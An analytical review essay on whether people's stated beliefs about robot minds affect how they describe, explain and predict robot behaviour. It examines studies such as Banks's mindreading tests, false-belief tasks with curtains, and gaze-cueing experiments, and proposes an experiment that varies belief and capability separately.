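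In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) holds that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has a meaning within a make-believe, and that people can still learn about the world from it. The make-believe is "prop-oriented", which means that people use it to find out or say something about real things. Someone who says that a town is on the heel of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but anyone who understands the remark can find the town on a map. A story about what a lawnmower wants could be useful for prediction in the same way, provided that the mower's behaviour determines what goes into the story.

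### Neither thing nor animal

All the positions so far assume that people class robots with machines or with creatures that have minds, or else suspend judgement. In their commentary, Förster, Broz and Neerincx argued that people see robots as a separate category of beings. The best-known evidence for something like this comes from a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, which Clark and Fischer discuss. In it, 90 children aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least about half must have said both. When asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit themselves. Some of this last group described it as in between, including one child who called it "half living, half not".

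Clark and Fischer think the children's mixed answers came from ambiguous questions. "Robovie" can refer to a machine, which has an owner, or to a character, who has feelings, so a child who interprets each question naturally will say that Robovie has both. Researchers could check this by asking about the machine and the character separately. Children who were only confused by the name should then answer easily, while those who really think of Robovie as half alive should still hesitate about the machine.

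Kahn and Solace Shen later suggested that robots might form a "new ontological category" for children who grow up with them. In *Extraordinary entities*, Weisman (2022) doubts that robots are so exceptional. Plants, germs and spirits are also hard to classify as animate or inanimate, and people have lived with plants throughout history. Reviewing earlier studies, she finds that older children and adults mostly agree that robots are not alive, and that people of all ages readily treat them as having goals and memories.

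Weisman distinguishes what kind of thing a robot is from which causes act on it. Physical causes such as gravity and friction act on a robot. Adults also explain its behaviour by psychological causes such as goals and perceptions, and children add social causes such as relationships. But hardly anyone except the youngest children thinks that biological causes such as illness and growth affect it. This combination is unusual, though people may think of gods and spirits in an even more unusual way, as having goals and relationships but not being subject to physical causes.

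The question about causes matters more to someone facing a moving robot. A child who can't say whether Robovie is alive may still have firm ideas about what will make it stop.

### Where the predictions differ

As long as a robot works normally, these attitudes should lead to much the same predictions. If someone asks Nao to put the fruit away, the realist and the agnostic will both expect it to use the apple bowl, just as the believer and the denier agreed about the cup. The engineer will predict the same from the detector's output and what the program does with it. The fictionalist will also agree, if the story matches how the robot actually behaves. John and Anne could pretend that Nao hates apples and is about to throw this one at the wall, but John would not actually expect the throw or move out of the way.

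Mistakes are more revealing. Suppose Nao's detector labels a red rubber ball "apple". Everyone who knows this will expect the ball to end up in the apple bowl. Now suppose Nao drops the ball and it bounces. Someone who thinks Nao literally believes the ball is an apple may expect Nao to change its mind, as a person would. The engineer, who is thinking only of the output of a program that uses shape and colour, will expect the same label again. An agnostic could make either prediction, depending on whether they assume Nao has a belief like a person's or something much simpler. The predictions therefore depend on how much people read into the word "believes", and their views about robot minds may well influence that.

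When a robot breaks down, the attitudes may affect what people say more than what they expect. Clark and Fischer ask whether someone whose robot stops moving will think the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died. Aibo's owners could say either. In an online forum they wrote that the dog was sad or angry, but 75% of their postings also contained words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy". An owner who says Aibo is asleep and puts it on to charge makes the same prediction as an engineer. Realists can know about batteries too, just as they know that hungry people faint. The predictions would differ if the battery were full and a realist concluded that the robot was sulking. The realist might then expect coaxing to work, while the others would expect to need to restart it.

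Weisman suggests that if thinking about minds automatically brings in ideas about living bodies, people might expect a robot to see badly at night, as humans do, or to avoid any goal that would destroy it. Someone who attributes psychological states to a robot without applying ideas about living bodies would expect neither, unless they knew something relevant about its camera or programming. She proposes this as a way to study how people's ideas about minds and bodies are related, but reports no results.

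The attitudes should also affect what people expect when they ask a robot to do something outside its job. Clark once rang a hotel in California to book a room and ended up chatting about high school with the woman who answered, who was in South Dakota, near where he grew up. Someone who believed a robot receptionist had a mind much like hers might expect it to chat in the same way. Clark and Fischer think that people treat robots as representatives of whoever is responsible for them, and expect a receptionist to know about schedules but not chemistry. That was a safe expectation of most robots when they wrote, but a receptionist that runs on a large language model can talk about chemistry and high school. This would surprise anyone who took it for a puppet with a short script, while someone who took it for a person might be surprised later if it had no memory of the conversation.

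## Whether people who deny robot minds still read them

The examples so far mostly involved imaginary observers. To learn whether real people who deny that robots have minds still work out what robots think and want, researchers have to ask the same people about both the denial and the robot's behaviour. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to examine whether people believe robots have minds. Several come close, but most of these examine how people describe or explain a robot's behaviour, and very few examine how people predict it.

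### Describing and explaining

In the 2008 experiment by Fussell and colleagues, participants saw a photograph of a robot or human interviewer and read transcripts of a health interview. The interviewer was polite in the version half of them read and impolite in the other. Participants summarised the interview in their own words and marked adjectives describing the interviewer as true or false. Later they answered a survey about whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. They readily described the robot in human terms in the summaries and the adjective task, but hardly did so in the survey.

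Thellman and Ziemke cite this experiment as evidence of a gap between how people describe robots and what they say when asked about robot minds, but it supports a narrower claim. The survey asked about robot interviewers in general, and someone can find one interviewer rude without having a view about the rest. It also asked largely about feelings, which people are especially reluctant to ascribe to robots, so a participant could have answered no throughout and still thought that the robot knew which question came next.

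People who had read about the robot interviewer also tended to describe robots as more human-like in the survey than people who had read about the human one. Fussell and colleagues expected people's abstract ideas about robots to become more human-like as they deal with robots more. If so, attribution and belief are connected, with encounters influencing beliefs. The independence claim concerns the opposite direction, whether beliefs influence predictions.

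People can attribute beliefs to a robot without using a mental verb, so counting mental verbs would miss some attributions. Asked why the kitchen robot opened the left-hand cupboard, someone might answer "because it thought the cup was in there" or just "because the cup was in there". Both answers give the robot's reason, but only the first contains a mental verb. De Graaf and Malle studied such choices in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019). In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise the evidence as showing that people spontaneously use the same tools to explain robots as to explain humans. These include choosing between reasons and mere causes, between beliefs and desires, and between stating a mental verb and leaving it out. Someone who denies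 that robots have minds and avoids the word "thinks" may therefore still be explaining the robot's behaviour by its beliefs. But the explanation alone doesn't show whether the speaker denies that robots have minds.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, asked 90 university students to judge eight captioned pictures. The pictures showed 47 of the students a woman in a kitchen and the other 43 a humanoid robot, both called Ellis. Ellis mopped the floor, burned a cake, and lied about having cooked the dinner, among other things. The students rated from 1 to 7 how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible each of seven kinds of cause was as an explanation for it, such as a conscious goal or a disposition.

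Students rated the human's and the robot's behaviour as almost equally intentional, with averages of 4.14 for the human and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the human had somewhat more control over what she did (4.61 against 4.08), and the gap was widest for lying and being happy. Ratings of the causes did not differ significantly in a reported 46 of 58 comparisons, although seven causes for eight behaviours would make 56. Most of the significant differences concerned goals and dispositions.

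The average intentionality ratings for the robot and the human matched only when good and bad behaviours were combined. Students rated the four good behaviours as more intentional in the human, at 5.40 against 5.00. For the overall averages to match, the four bad ones must have averaged about 3.3 for the robot and 2.9 for the human. Thellman and colleagues report this direction in their discussion but the opposite in their results, which must be a slip. They could also easily have missed smaller differences, because with groups of this size a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations cannot reach statistical significance.

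The captions also described some of Ellis's mental states, so the students did not have to infer them. One caption said that Ellis "is happy to be in the kitchen", which guided readers much as Heider and Simmel guided their second group by telling them to treat the triangles as people. The study compared how students interpreted a human and a robot, and did not compare students who believe robots have minds with students who deny it.

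### Five tests of mindreading

Jaime Banks did measure both in an experiment published in 2020. She adapted five tests that psychologists use to study how people read one another's minds. The tests covered a white lie, the intention behind a behaviour, the emotion in a face, the emotion in a voice, and a false belief. Participants judged either a human or one of three robots, which varied in how human-like they were. Coders classified the answers by, for instance, whether a participant had explained a facial expression by an emotion. Banks also recorded whether participants explicitly ascribed a mind to the agent.

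The signs of mindreading were similar for the robots and the human, as long as the social cues were similar and people could interpret them. However, nobody detected sarcasm in the least human-like robot. The signs were not associated with whether people said the robot had a mind. Banks suggests that people's quick social reactions may compete with rules of thumb and deliberation about what a robot is. Fiala, Arico and Nichols had proposed much the same division between fast and slow judgements.

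In a follow-up, *Of Like Mind* (2021), Banks ran the five tests again, by video and with the robot in the room, and found that people read robots and humans in mostly similar ways. The robot, Ray, had a human-like face for some participants and a machine-like one for others. Koban and Banks later reanalysed the answers of the 125 people who had judged Ray by video and the 74 who had shared a room with it. In the published table, 70% of the video group and 53% of the in-person group said Ray had a mind, but the first figure should probably be 30%, since the paper's regression suggests that the table swaps that group's yes and no counts. Whichever figure is right, the robot's presence may not explain the difference between the groups, because the in-person group were all students and averaged 20 years old, while the video group mixed students with people recruited online and averaged 33.

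Their reanalysis also helps in interpreting the earlier null result. In both groups, people who rated Ray's capacity to feel more highly were more likely to say yes to the question about a mind. That correlation would not have appeared if people had answered more or less at random, so the question evidently measures something. But the rating was also an answer to a direct question, and Koban and Banks accept that such questions may capture people's reflections on their own thinking better than the thinking itself.

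### What a missing correlation shows

Banks's 2020 result is the most direct evidence that people's mindreading is separate from their stated beliefs. If some people who said the robot had no mind still inferred what it believed or intended, then denying that a robot has a mind does not prevent such inferences. A few clear cases would be enough to refute Wiese and colleagues' view that people must first decide whether an agent can have intentions.

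Showing that belief makes no difference at all is much harder. If a study of 100 people finds a correlation of exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2. An effect is even harder to rule out when few people give one of the answers. Only about 10 to 20% of Banks's participants explained the intentional behaviour in mental terms, and about the same share explained the facial expression by an emotion.

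Suppose that 50 people in a study of 100 say that the robot has a mind and 50 say that it doesn't. Ten of the believers explain its behaviour in mental terms, but only five of the deniers do:

| | Gives a mental explanation | Gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Says the robot has a mind | 10 | 40 |
| Says it has no mind | 5 | 45 |

In this invented study, believers are twice as likely as deniers to explain the robot's behaviour in terms of its mind. But the correlation is only 0.14, too small to be statistically significant with 100 people, so a researcher would report no association. Even if all 15 mental explanations came from believers, the correlation would be only 0.42.

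If people responded similarly to all the agents, the low rates mean that most of those who judged the human also gave no mental explanation on these two measures, though they presumably had no doubt that humans have minds. Failing to mention a mental state is therefore poor evidence that someone hasn't inferred one.

A correlation can also be missing because two effects cancel out. Believers might try harder than deniers to work out what a robot is thinking, but also overestimate how much it thinks like a human, and so do no better on a test. To show that belief makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test enough people to rule out a difference of that size.

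### Robots with eyes

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster found a case in which considered and automatic judgements changed in the same direction. According to Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025), giving a robot eyes strengthened people's sense that it had a mind. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, describes the two experiments. In one, 200 adults looked at computer-generated pictures of humanoid robots, with and without eyes, and rated each from 1 to 9 on capacities such as acting with self-control and feeling fear. They rated the robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience, and the effect was larger for robots that looked like children.

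In the other experiment, 100 different adults took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair pictures with words. Fifty-one sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and 49 sorted words about experience, such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". Both groups were quicker to pair the robots that had eyes with the words for having a mind. Linnunsalo told Dolan that the team had been surprised that the ratings and the reaction times agreed.

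This result and Banks's finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A heatwave raises sales of both ice cream and electric fans, even if people who buy fans are no more likely than others to buy ice cream. Eyes could similarly raise people's ratings and automatic associations on average, even if the people with the strongest associations were no more likely than others to give high ratings. Different people took part in the two experiments, so nobody can check whether those with stronger associations also gave higher ratings.

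The association test may also have measured something other than a judgement about robots. A person could quickly link eyes with "emotional" because human eyes express emotion, even if they were certain that no robot feels any. Still, the ratings count against the idea that a face affects only people's automatic reactions and not their considered opinions. The participants saw only still images, so it is unclear whether the effect would persist when people meet a real robot. They also rated capacities, which is different from saying that a robot has a mind, and they did not predict any behaviour.

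### Measuring predictions

Describing or explaining what a robot has already done does not test whether someone can predict what it will do. Thellman and Ziemke therefore require any study of whether the intentional stance is useful to measure people's predictions, and to give good reason to think that these come from specific mental states people ascribed to the robot. The students who judged Ellis and the participants in Fussell and colleagues' study made no predictions. In its usual form, the false-belief test is the only one of Banks's five tests that requires a prediction and ties it to a particular belief.

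The simplest test is to give adults an ordinary false-belief task with a robot as the believer. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) did this with the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away. When children fail with a human Sally, psychologists usually conclude that they did not ascribe a false belief to her. Adults who fail with a robot may suppose, perhaps wrongly, that it can detect the object through a lid or a wall. They would then still be ascribing a belief to the robot, but a true one, and would predict that it will look in the object's new location.

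Asking where a robot "thinks" an object is might itself suggest to participants that the robot thinks. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that researchers who worry about this can record eye movements or reaction times instead, without asking participants to predict anything. But psychologists disagree about whether such implicit tasks measure mindreading even when the agent is human.

In 2013, Sciutti and colleagues found that people look towards the goal of a robot's action before the robot gets there, which suggests that they see the action as directed at a goal. Thellman and Ziemke count this study among the very few earlier ones that measured prediction, but consider it weaker evidence than a false-belief task because researchers cannot always tell which looks are anticipatory. A viewer might also look ahead only because they expect a moving hand to keep going in the same direction.

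Tidoni, Holle and colleagues (2022), in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, found that seeing where a human looked helped people predict an action, but seeing where a robot looked did not. This difference may have nothing to do with whether people believe robots have minds, because humans and robots also look different, and people have had a lifetime's practice at following human eyes.

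### The robot behind the curtain

The most detailed test that meets the requirement is in *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020), which combined a false-belief task with eye tracking. Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot facing two containers, one holding a ball. When an experimenter asked where the ball was, the robot pointed. The experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot, silently moved the ball to the other container, and asked again. The eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at before the robot moved.

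With a blackout curtain, 11 of the 13 people whose eye movements revealed a prediction expected the robot to point to the ball's old location. They evidently assumed that the robot, like them, couldn't see through the curtain. With a transparent curtain, four of ten expected the old location and six the new one, so people seem to have been unsure whether a robot could see through clear plastic. Each group had 30 members, but most made no eye movement that counted as a prediction, so the results depend on a minority who may not have been typical.

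Thellman and Ziemke then showed people a robot whose senses were unlike a human's. It always pointed to the right container when it was behind the blackout curtain and to the wrong container when it was behind the transparent curtain. People's predictions were correct 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and between 69% and 75% on the next three. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can gradually learn what a robot perceives by watching it.

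That may be right, but viewers could have learned a simpler rule. Someone who notices that the robot behind the blackout curtain always points to the ball can predict it correctly without considering what it sees or believes. The first trial is better evidence of mindreading, because viewers had not yet seen how the robot responded after the ball had moved behind the curtain. An experimenter could test what viewers had learned by covering the containers with something new, such as a cardboard box, and checking whether viewers expected the robot to see through that too.

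Two further experiments gave less clear results. In one, the containers made distinctive noises, so a person behind the curtain could have heard the ball move. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people expected the robot to hear it, but they report that all eight measurable looks went to the left arm, which in their design means the opposite. In the other experiment, they told some participants beforehand what the robot could and could not perceive. Those participants were right in 24 of 38 predictions (63%), compared with 16 of 36 (44%) for the rest, but the difference was not significant. The information helped significantly only with the blackout curtain.

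These experiments compared curtains and instructions rather than believers and deniers. But if the participants' views were like those of the Swedish questionnaire respondents, most of the 11 people who used the robot's outdated information to predict its behaviour would have denied that robots have genuine thoughts. This indirectly supports the claim that deniers are ready to take the intentional stance. A direct test would need only one more question, about whether the robot has a mind, with "don't know" among the answers.

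### Expecting a robot to see through a trick

Psychologists call beliefs about what someone else believes or intends second-order beliefs. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, tested whether people ascribe these to robots. In an online study, 155 participants watched a video in which someone hid a ball under one of two cups in front of a humanoid robot called Pepper, then deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball. Nineteen per cent predicted that Pepper would find the ball anyway. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants implicitly assumed Pepper knew the person was trying to trick it.

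The participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot, in which it proposed ways of dividing resources. Thellman and de Graaf report that those who had expected the robot to see through the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers from it, but their explicit ratings of its ability to reason about other minds were no different from the other participants'. Watching the robot find the ball changed people's ratings but not how they played.

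As in Banks's experiment, what people said about the robot did not match what their other responses suggested. But the ratings covered only one sophisticated ability, understanding deception, and a person could doubt that Pepper has it while being sure that Pepper has a mind, or the reverse. The 19% also may not have been thinking about deception. Some may have guessed, and others may have assumed that Pepper could detect a ball under a cup. In the curtain experiment, where nobody was trying to trick the robot, two of the 13 measurable predictions (15%) were that it would know where the ball was despite the blackout curtain. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but they show that some people expect robots to have unusual senses.

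Thellman and de Graaf argue that today's robots act mainly on information about their surroundings and lack a working equivalent of the human ability to reason about other minds. If so, anyone who expects a robot to notice it is being tricked will usually be wrong, whatever they believe about robot minds.

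## Whether changing the belief changes how people treat a robot's behaviour

People who think robots have minds may also differ from people who deny it in age, education or experience of machines. If the two groups treated a robot differently, the belief might not be the reason. Researchers could test this by changing only the belief. They can't change it directly, but they can tell people different things about the same robot, or show them agents that look more or less like a person, and compare the results. Some of these experiments examine how readily people take the intentional stance, some examine which mental states they ascribe, and a few examine what they predict. Very few checked whether participants' beliefs had changed.

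### Where the robot will reach

The psychologist Daniel Levin and colleagues study people's ideas about machines by asking for predictions. Vanderbilt University's *Concepts About Agency* explains that they do this because people may mean different things by "intelligent" when they talk about a computer and when they talk about a person. In one scenario, an agent picks a toy duck over a toy truck, and the toys then swap places. People who think the agent wanted the duck should expect it to go for the duck again, while those who think it was only repeating a movement should expect it to reach for the old spot, where the truck now is.

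Levin, Saylor and colleagues (2006), in *Thinking About Thinking in Computers, Robots, and People*, gave six scenarios of this kind to 33 people. Each person judged one agent: a man called John, a robot with a head, arms and legs, or a computer with a camera and a lifting device. In another scenario, the agent copies someone who throws balls into a basket, and people predicted whether it would copy a miss or get the ball in. People made the goal-directed prediction 59% of the time for John, 45% for the robot and 38% for the computer. Only the difference between John and the computer was statistically significant, and the wording may explain part of it, because the researchers described John's actions in intentional language and the computer's in more mechanical terms.

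The robot's 45% average is misleading, because in every scenario the robot scored either above John or below the computer. Levin and his colleagues suggest that people had no general idea of how robots behave and worked out each case separately.

Levin, Killingsworth and colleagues (2013) later ran a larger set of experiments, published in *Tests of Concepts About Different Kinds of Minds*. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in these experiments distinguished sharply between humans and both kinds of machine, and that giving the robot a human shape or a human-like reach made no difference. People predicted more goal-directed behaviour from the robot only after paying close attention as it made a series of choices between two objects.

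These experiments are unusual in studying prediction itself, but they compare people's predictions for different agents, whereas the independence claim is about different people's predictions for the same agent. Someone who expects the robot to reach for the truck may doubt that its camera and software can tell a truck from a duck, or may think its goal is to reach a certain spot. An engineer who knows that the robot recognises ducks would predict the "intentional" answer from the design stance. Watching the robot choose would help all of them predict its behaviour by showing what it bases its choices on, whether or not it also makes the robot seem to have a mind.

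Levin's group found that people's predictions of an agent's behaviour correlated with whether they said it had goals. We would expect this if people use the goals they ascribe to an agent to predict what it will do, but it doesn't show that they believed the goals were real.

Thinking harder may make people see machines as more like humans. Baker and colleagues report that in earlier work, people who answered the prediction questions slowly distinguished less between humans and machines than people who answered fast. In their own two experiments, they tried to unsettle people by asking them to write reasons for or against believing in God, then showed them a video of a robot whose behaviour was open to interpretation. People who reported more mental conflict attributed more of a mind to the robot. This result concerns the mental states people ascribed to the robot, not their predictions of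 its behaviour. It is also a correlation, so the robot may have caused the conflict.

### Games against people and machines

Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008), in *Can Machines Think?*, scanned the brains of 20 men while they played a game against four partners: a computer, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a humanoid robot with the face and size of a small child, and a person. The men met all four beforehand. Every partner's moves followed a random sequence, but all 20 men believed the games were real.

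On each turn both players chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 20 points. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the other player 10. If both defected, neither got anything. The researchers call this a prisoner's dilemma, but defecting never earned a player more points, as it always does in a real one. The men had a reason to defect only because the researchers also told them to win each series against the partner. A player who wanted both to score points and to win would want to predict the partner's move. Defecting against a partner who is about to cooperate puts the player ten points ahead without lowering his own score, but defecting against one who is about to defect leaves him with nothing instead of ten points.

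Activity in two brain areas associated with thinking about other people's minds rose steadily from the computer to the Lego arms, the humanoid and the person. But the men defected about 60% of the time against every partner, and their reaction times didn't differ significantly either.

The men seem to have thought about some partners' minds more than others' while playing the same way against all of them. This fits the independence claim but doesn't establish it, because the men's choices don't show what they predicted. Two players can both defect 60% of the time while expecting quite different things from their partners. The partners' moves were random, so no one could have predicted them better than by chance, and the game could not show whether the men predicted people more accurately than machines. The scans are only indirect evidence about readiness to take the intentional stance. Wykowska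 (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, notes that one of the areas, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is also involved in shifting attention.

Jastrzab Binney, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, ran a similar experiment in which 42 men played rock-paper-scissors. Their partners were a woman, a humanoid robot, a forklift-equipped robot whose only human feature was its expressive eyes, and a computer. The men saw the same thing on screen during every game, and only short videos before and after reminded them whom they were playing. The researchers also fixed the wins and losses.

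Activity in several of the same areas was again higher for the human partner, but the robots mostly did not differ from the computer. In the right temporo-parietal area, activity for the human partner differed from activity for both robots but not for the computer, which is odd if that area tracks how much of a mind a partner seems to have. During the games, activity in these areas did not rise above its resting level for any partner. The researchers suggest that people think about other people when they have nothing to do, which would raise the resting level.

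Jastrzab Binney and colleagues also report a significant upward trend from the computer to the human, as Krach and colleagues did. Such a trend does not show that every step towards human appearance increases activity. If activity were 0 for the computer and both robots, and 1 for the human, a straight line would still account for 60% of the variation among the four averages, and the trend could easily be significant. Krach and colleagues tested for a bend in the line and found none, but with 20 people they could have missed one.

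Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, blended pictures of a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a woman in steps of 10%, and asked 160 people how far each face seemed to have a mind, feel pain or enjoy the company of friends. Ratings stayed flat from the mechanical robot to the humanoid and rose only once the pictures contained some of the woman's features, which suggests that mind ratings jump rather than rise steadily as a face becomes more human. The study measured the mental states people ascribed to the faces and did not ask them to predict behaviour.

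In both games, the human and machine opponents differed in more than whether they had a mind. Jastrzab Binney and colleagues told players that the computer chose at random and that the robots had artificial intelligence and would play strategically. Against a random opponent, every strategy in rock-paper-scissors wins a third of the time on average, so trying to predict its next move is pointless. A player who believed the instructions therefore had a reason to ignore the computer's "thoughts" even if he was sure it had them. Afterwards, the men did not rate the computer as less strategic than the other opponents. The instruction may have made little impression, or its effect may have worn off as they won and lost equally often against everyone.

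Older experiments share the problem. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes games in which people played the same sequence of moves twice, supposedly against a human one time and a computer the other. They showed more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when they thought the partner was human. The paper correctly concludes that beliefs about the partner produced the effect. But the researchers had also said that the computer chose at random or, in another study, followed simple fixed rules, so players could have been responding to what they believed the partner was, how they believed it played, or both.

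### Following a robot's gaze

When a face on a screen looks to one side, people are slightly quicker to identify a letter that appears on that side, even if they know that the gaze does not predict where the letter will be. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, used this effect to test whether people respond differently to a gaze they believe has a mind behind it. They showed everyone the same photographs of a woman and a robot and varied only what they said about them. These were the average advantages, in milliseconds:

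| What participants heard | Woman's face | Robot's face |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 | 5 |
| A human, and a robot whose eyes a human controls | 14 | 15 |
| A human-like mannequin and a robot | 4 | 4 |

The first row comes from 23 people and the other two from 47 more, in two groups. The differences are small compared with the response times of about 450 milliseconds, but a third experiment with a different task showed the same pattern. The pictures never changed, so the instructions must have caused the differences.

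Wiese and colleagues conclude that taking the intentional stance affects attention. But they labelled the conditions "intentional stance likely" and "unlikely" in advance and did not measure whether participants took the stance. Participants never had to predict where the face would look or say what it wanted. No one said that the robot itself had a mind, and in the second row the mind belongs to a person working the controls.

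People may simply follow a gaze when they think it could be useful. A person's gaze is more likely to be useful than a mannequin's, because people usually look at things for a reason. Wykowska describes a later experiment by Abubshait and Wiese in which a face looked towards the place where a target was about to appear either half the time or 80% of the time. How closely people followed the gaze depended on its reliability, not on whether the face was human or robotic.

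In *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) used the same robot throughout but blocked its view in half of the trials. Forty-six people sat facing Nao, the small humanoid, which turned its head towards one of two screens, sometimes with a barrier between it and the screens. People responded faster to letters on the side Nao faced, by a median of 13 milliseconds without the barrier and 9 with it, a significant difference.

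Blocking Nao's view with a barrier gives people no reason to change their opinion about whether it has a mind. The result therefore concerns whether people think Nao can see the letter, and suggests that they take this into account within a fraction of a second. Most of the participants had seen a Nao before and had taken part in earlier robot research, so they were unlikely to mistake it for anything but a machine, but the researchers didn't ask whether they thought it had a mind. Most of the effect remained with the barrier in place, so people must follow a robot's head partly out of habit, regardless of what it can see. In studies that block a human face's view, the effect has variously weakened, disappeared or stayed the same.

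### Mental and mechanical descriptions

The InStance questionnaire measures something closer to people's readiness to explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) made 34 strips of three photographs showing the humanoid robot iCub grasping, pointing or looking at things. Under each strip is a slider between a mental explanation of the robot's behaviour, such as curiosity or a desire, and a mechanical one, such as calibration or a malfunction. Scores run from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

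The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 41. The researchers found that this was significantly above 0 and concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance toward iCub. This was a weak test, because the score would have been close to 0 only if almost everyone had pushed the slider to the mechanical end almost every time. It is also hard to say whether 41 is low without a human comparison. The researchers tried the questionnaire with photographs of a person, but participants found mechanical descriptions of a human too strange.

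Participants also can't rate the two descriptions separately, because moving the slider toward one moves it away from the other. An engineer who thinks iCub "wants" the ball in the sense that its program has selected it as a target might accept both descriptions, and would have to leave the slider in the middle. Someone who found both descriptions silly might do the same.

The differences between strips are more informative than the average. One strip scored 10 and another 78, even though the same people were judging the same robot within a few minutes and presumably did not keep changing their belief about whether it had a mind. What a robot appears to be doing can therefore shift people's descriptions a long way from mechanical to mental without any change in that belief.

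The successor test shows the same thing more clearly. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the original strips to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. These fell into two groups. The average score was 51 for strips showing iCub with a person and 31 for strips showing it alone.

Spatola and colleagues expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to give fewer mental descriptions, because they would look for a mechanical explanation. These people actually gave slightly more (correlations of 0.22 and 0.26), although Spatola and colleagues describe this in their results section as confirming the hypothesis. The finding fits Baker and colleagues' suggestion that people sometimes first treat a robot as a mere machine and become more willing to see a mind in it as they think.

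Researchers have since used the questionnaire to test whether spending time with a robot changes people's answers. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues (2021), in *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience*, ran three experiments in which people spent time with an iCub that behaved either like a human or like a machine. People chose more mental descriptions after an experience that the human-like iCub appeared to share with them, but not after time with the machine-like one.

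Despite the title, this is weak evidence about belief. The researchers varied the robot's behaviour, and the scores that rose were for descriptions of photographs. Someone who had just watched iCub react as a person would might find "it is curious" a better description without believing that the robot had experienced anything. The scores measure how readily people describe a robot in mental terms, and they would be the same whether people had changed their beliefs or only their choice of words.

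In Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022), *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub*, people were also more likely to see iCub as an intentional agent after tracking and detecting targets together with it. By then they had learned something about what iCub could do, and that alone might explain the change.

Effects found online may not hold when people meet a real robot. In 2020, Sebastian Wallkötter and colleagues reported that the way they introduced a robot changed how much of a mind people perceived in it online, but that the effect did not recur when people met the robot in person. People who meet a robot can learn a lot by watching it, so the introduction may have little influence on them.

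### What people learn from "it is a machine"

Nearly all of these experiments changed what people could expect of an agent along with any belief about its mind:

| What researchers varied | What people could conclude about a mind | What they could conclude about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a person, or a computer that plays at random | Only the person has one | Only the person is worth trying to outguess |
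| A person controls the eyes, or they belong to a mannequin | Someone is looking, or nobody is | The gaze may point at something, or at nothing |
| iCub reacts like a human, or like a machine | It may have experiences | It will go on reacting that way |
| A barrier blocks Nao's view | Nothing new | Nao cannot respond to what is on the screen |

The researchers wanted to vary M, a person's view about whether the mental states are real. But someone who hears that a partner is "only a computer" may also revise the inputs to the earlier function, f(B, G, R, S). They may revise B because the partner may not see or remember what a person would, G if they suppose that it doesn't care about winning, and R if they expect it to follow a rule whatever happens. Any of these revisions could change a prediction even if M had no effect.

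The confound can also hide an effect. Both groups might predict that a robot will succeed, one group because it expects a mind to be flexible and the other because it expects a machine to be precise.

Keeping the behaviour constant helps but does not remove the problem. *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"* describes a brain-scanning study in which people chatted with a researcher's confederate or with a robotic head that the same confederate secretly controlled. Because they did not know they were talking to the same person throughout, they could still have expected the head to misunderstand a joke or lose track of the conversation.

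### How to separate the two

An experiment with the kitchen robot could vary belief and capability independently. Half the participants would first watch recordings of the robot finding objects behind closed cupboard doors, and the other half would watch it fail to find them. Both groups would keep watching until they could reliably say what it can detect.

The researchers would then tell some participants from each half that the robot's controller is made of living nerve cells and that its makers are convinced it has thoughts. They would tell the rest that it runs on ordinary chips and that its makers are convinced it has none. They would tell everyone, truthfully, that the recordings show how the robot behaves. Several of the Swedish respondents who denied that robots think gave robots' lack of biology as a reason, so the story about nerve cells might persuade some people that this one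 does.

Now the cup moves from the left-hand cupboard to the right-hand one while the camera is off. People who have seen the robot detect things through doors should expect it to open the right-hand cupboard, and the others should expect it to open the left-hand one. If the independence claim is correct, the story about nerve cells should not change predictions in either group.

The same participants could help test the other versions of the claim. Before predicting, each could choose to read either a record of what the robot had seen or a page about its program. People who believed the robot had a mind might choose the record more often, which would be a difference in readiness. All the participants could also say what the robot would be like after fetching the cup twenty times. If only the believers expected it to be fed up, the two groups would be ascribing different states to it.

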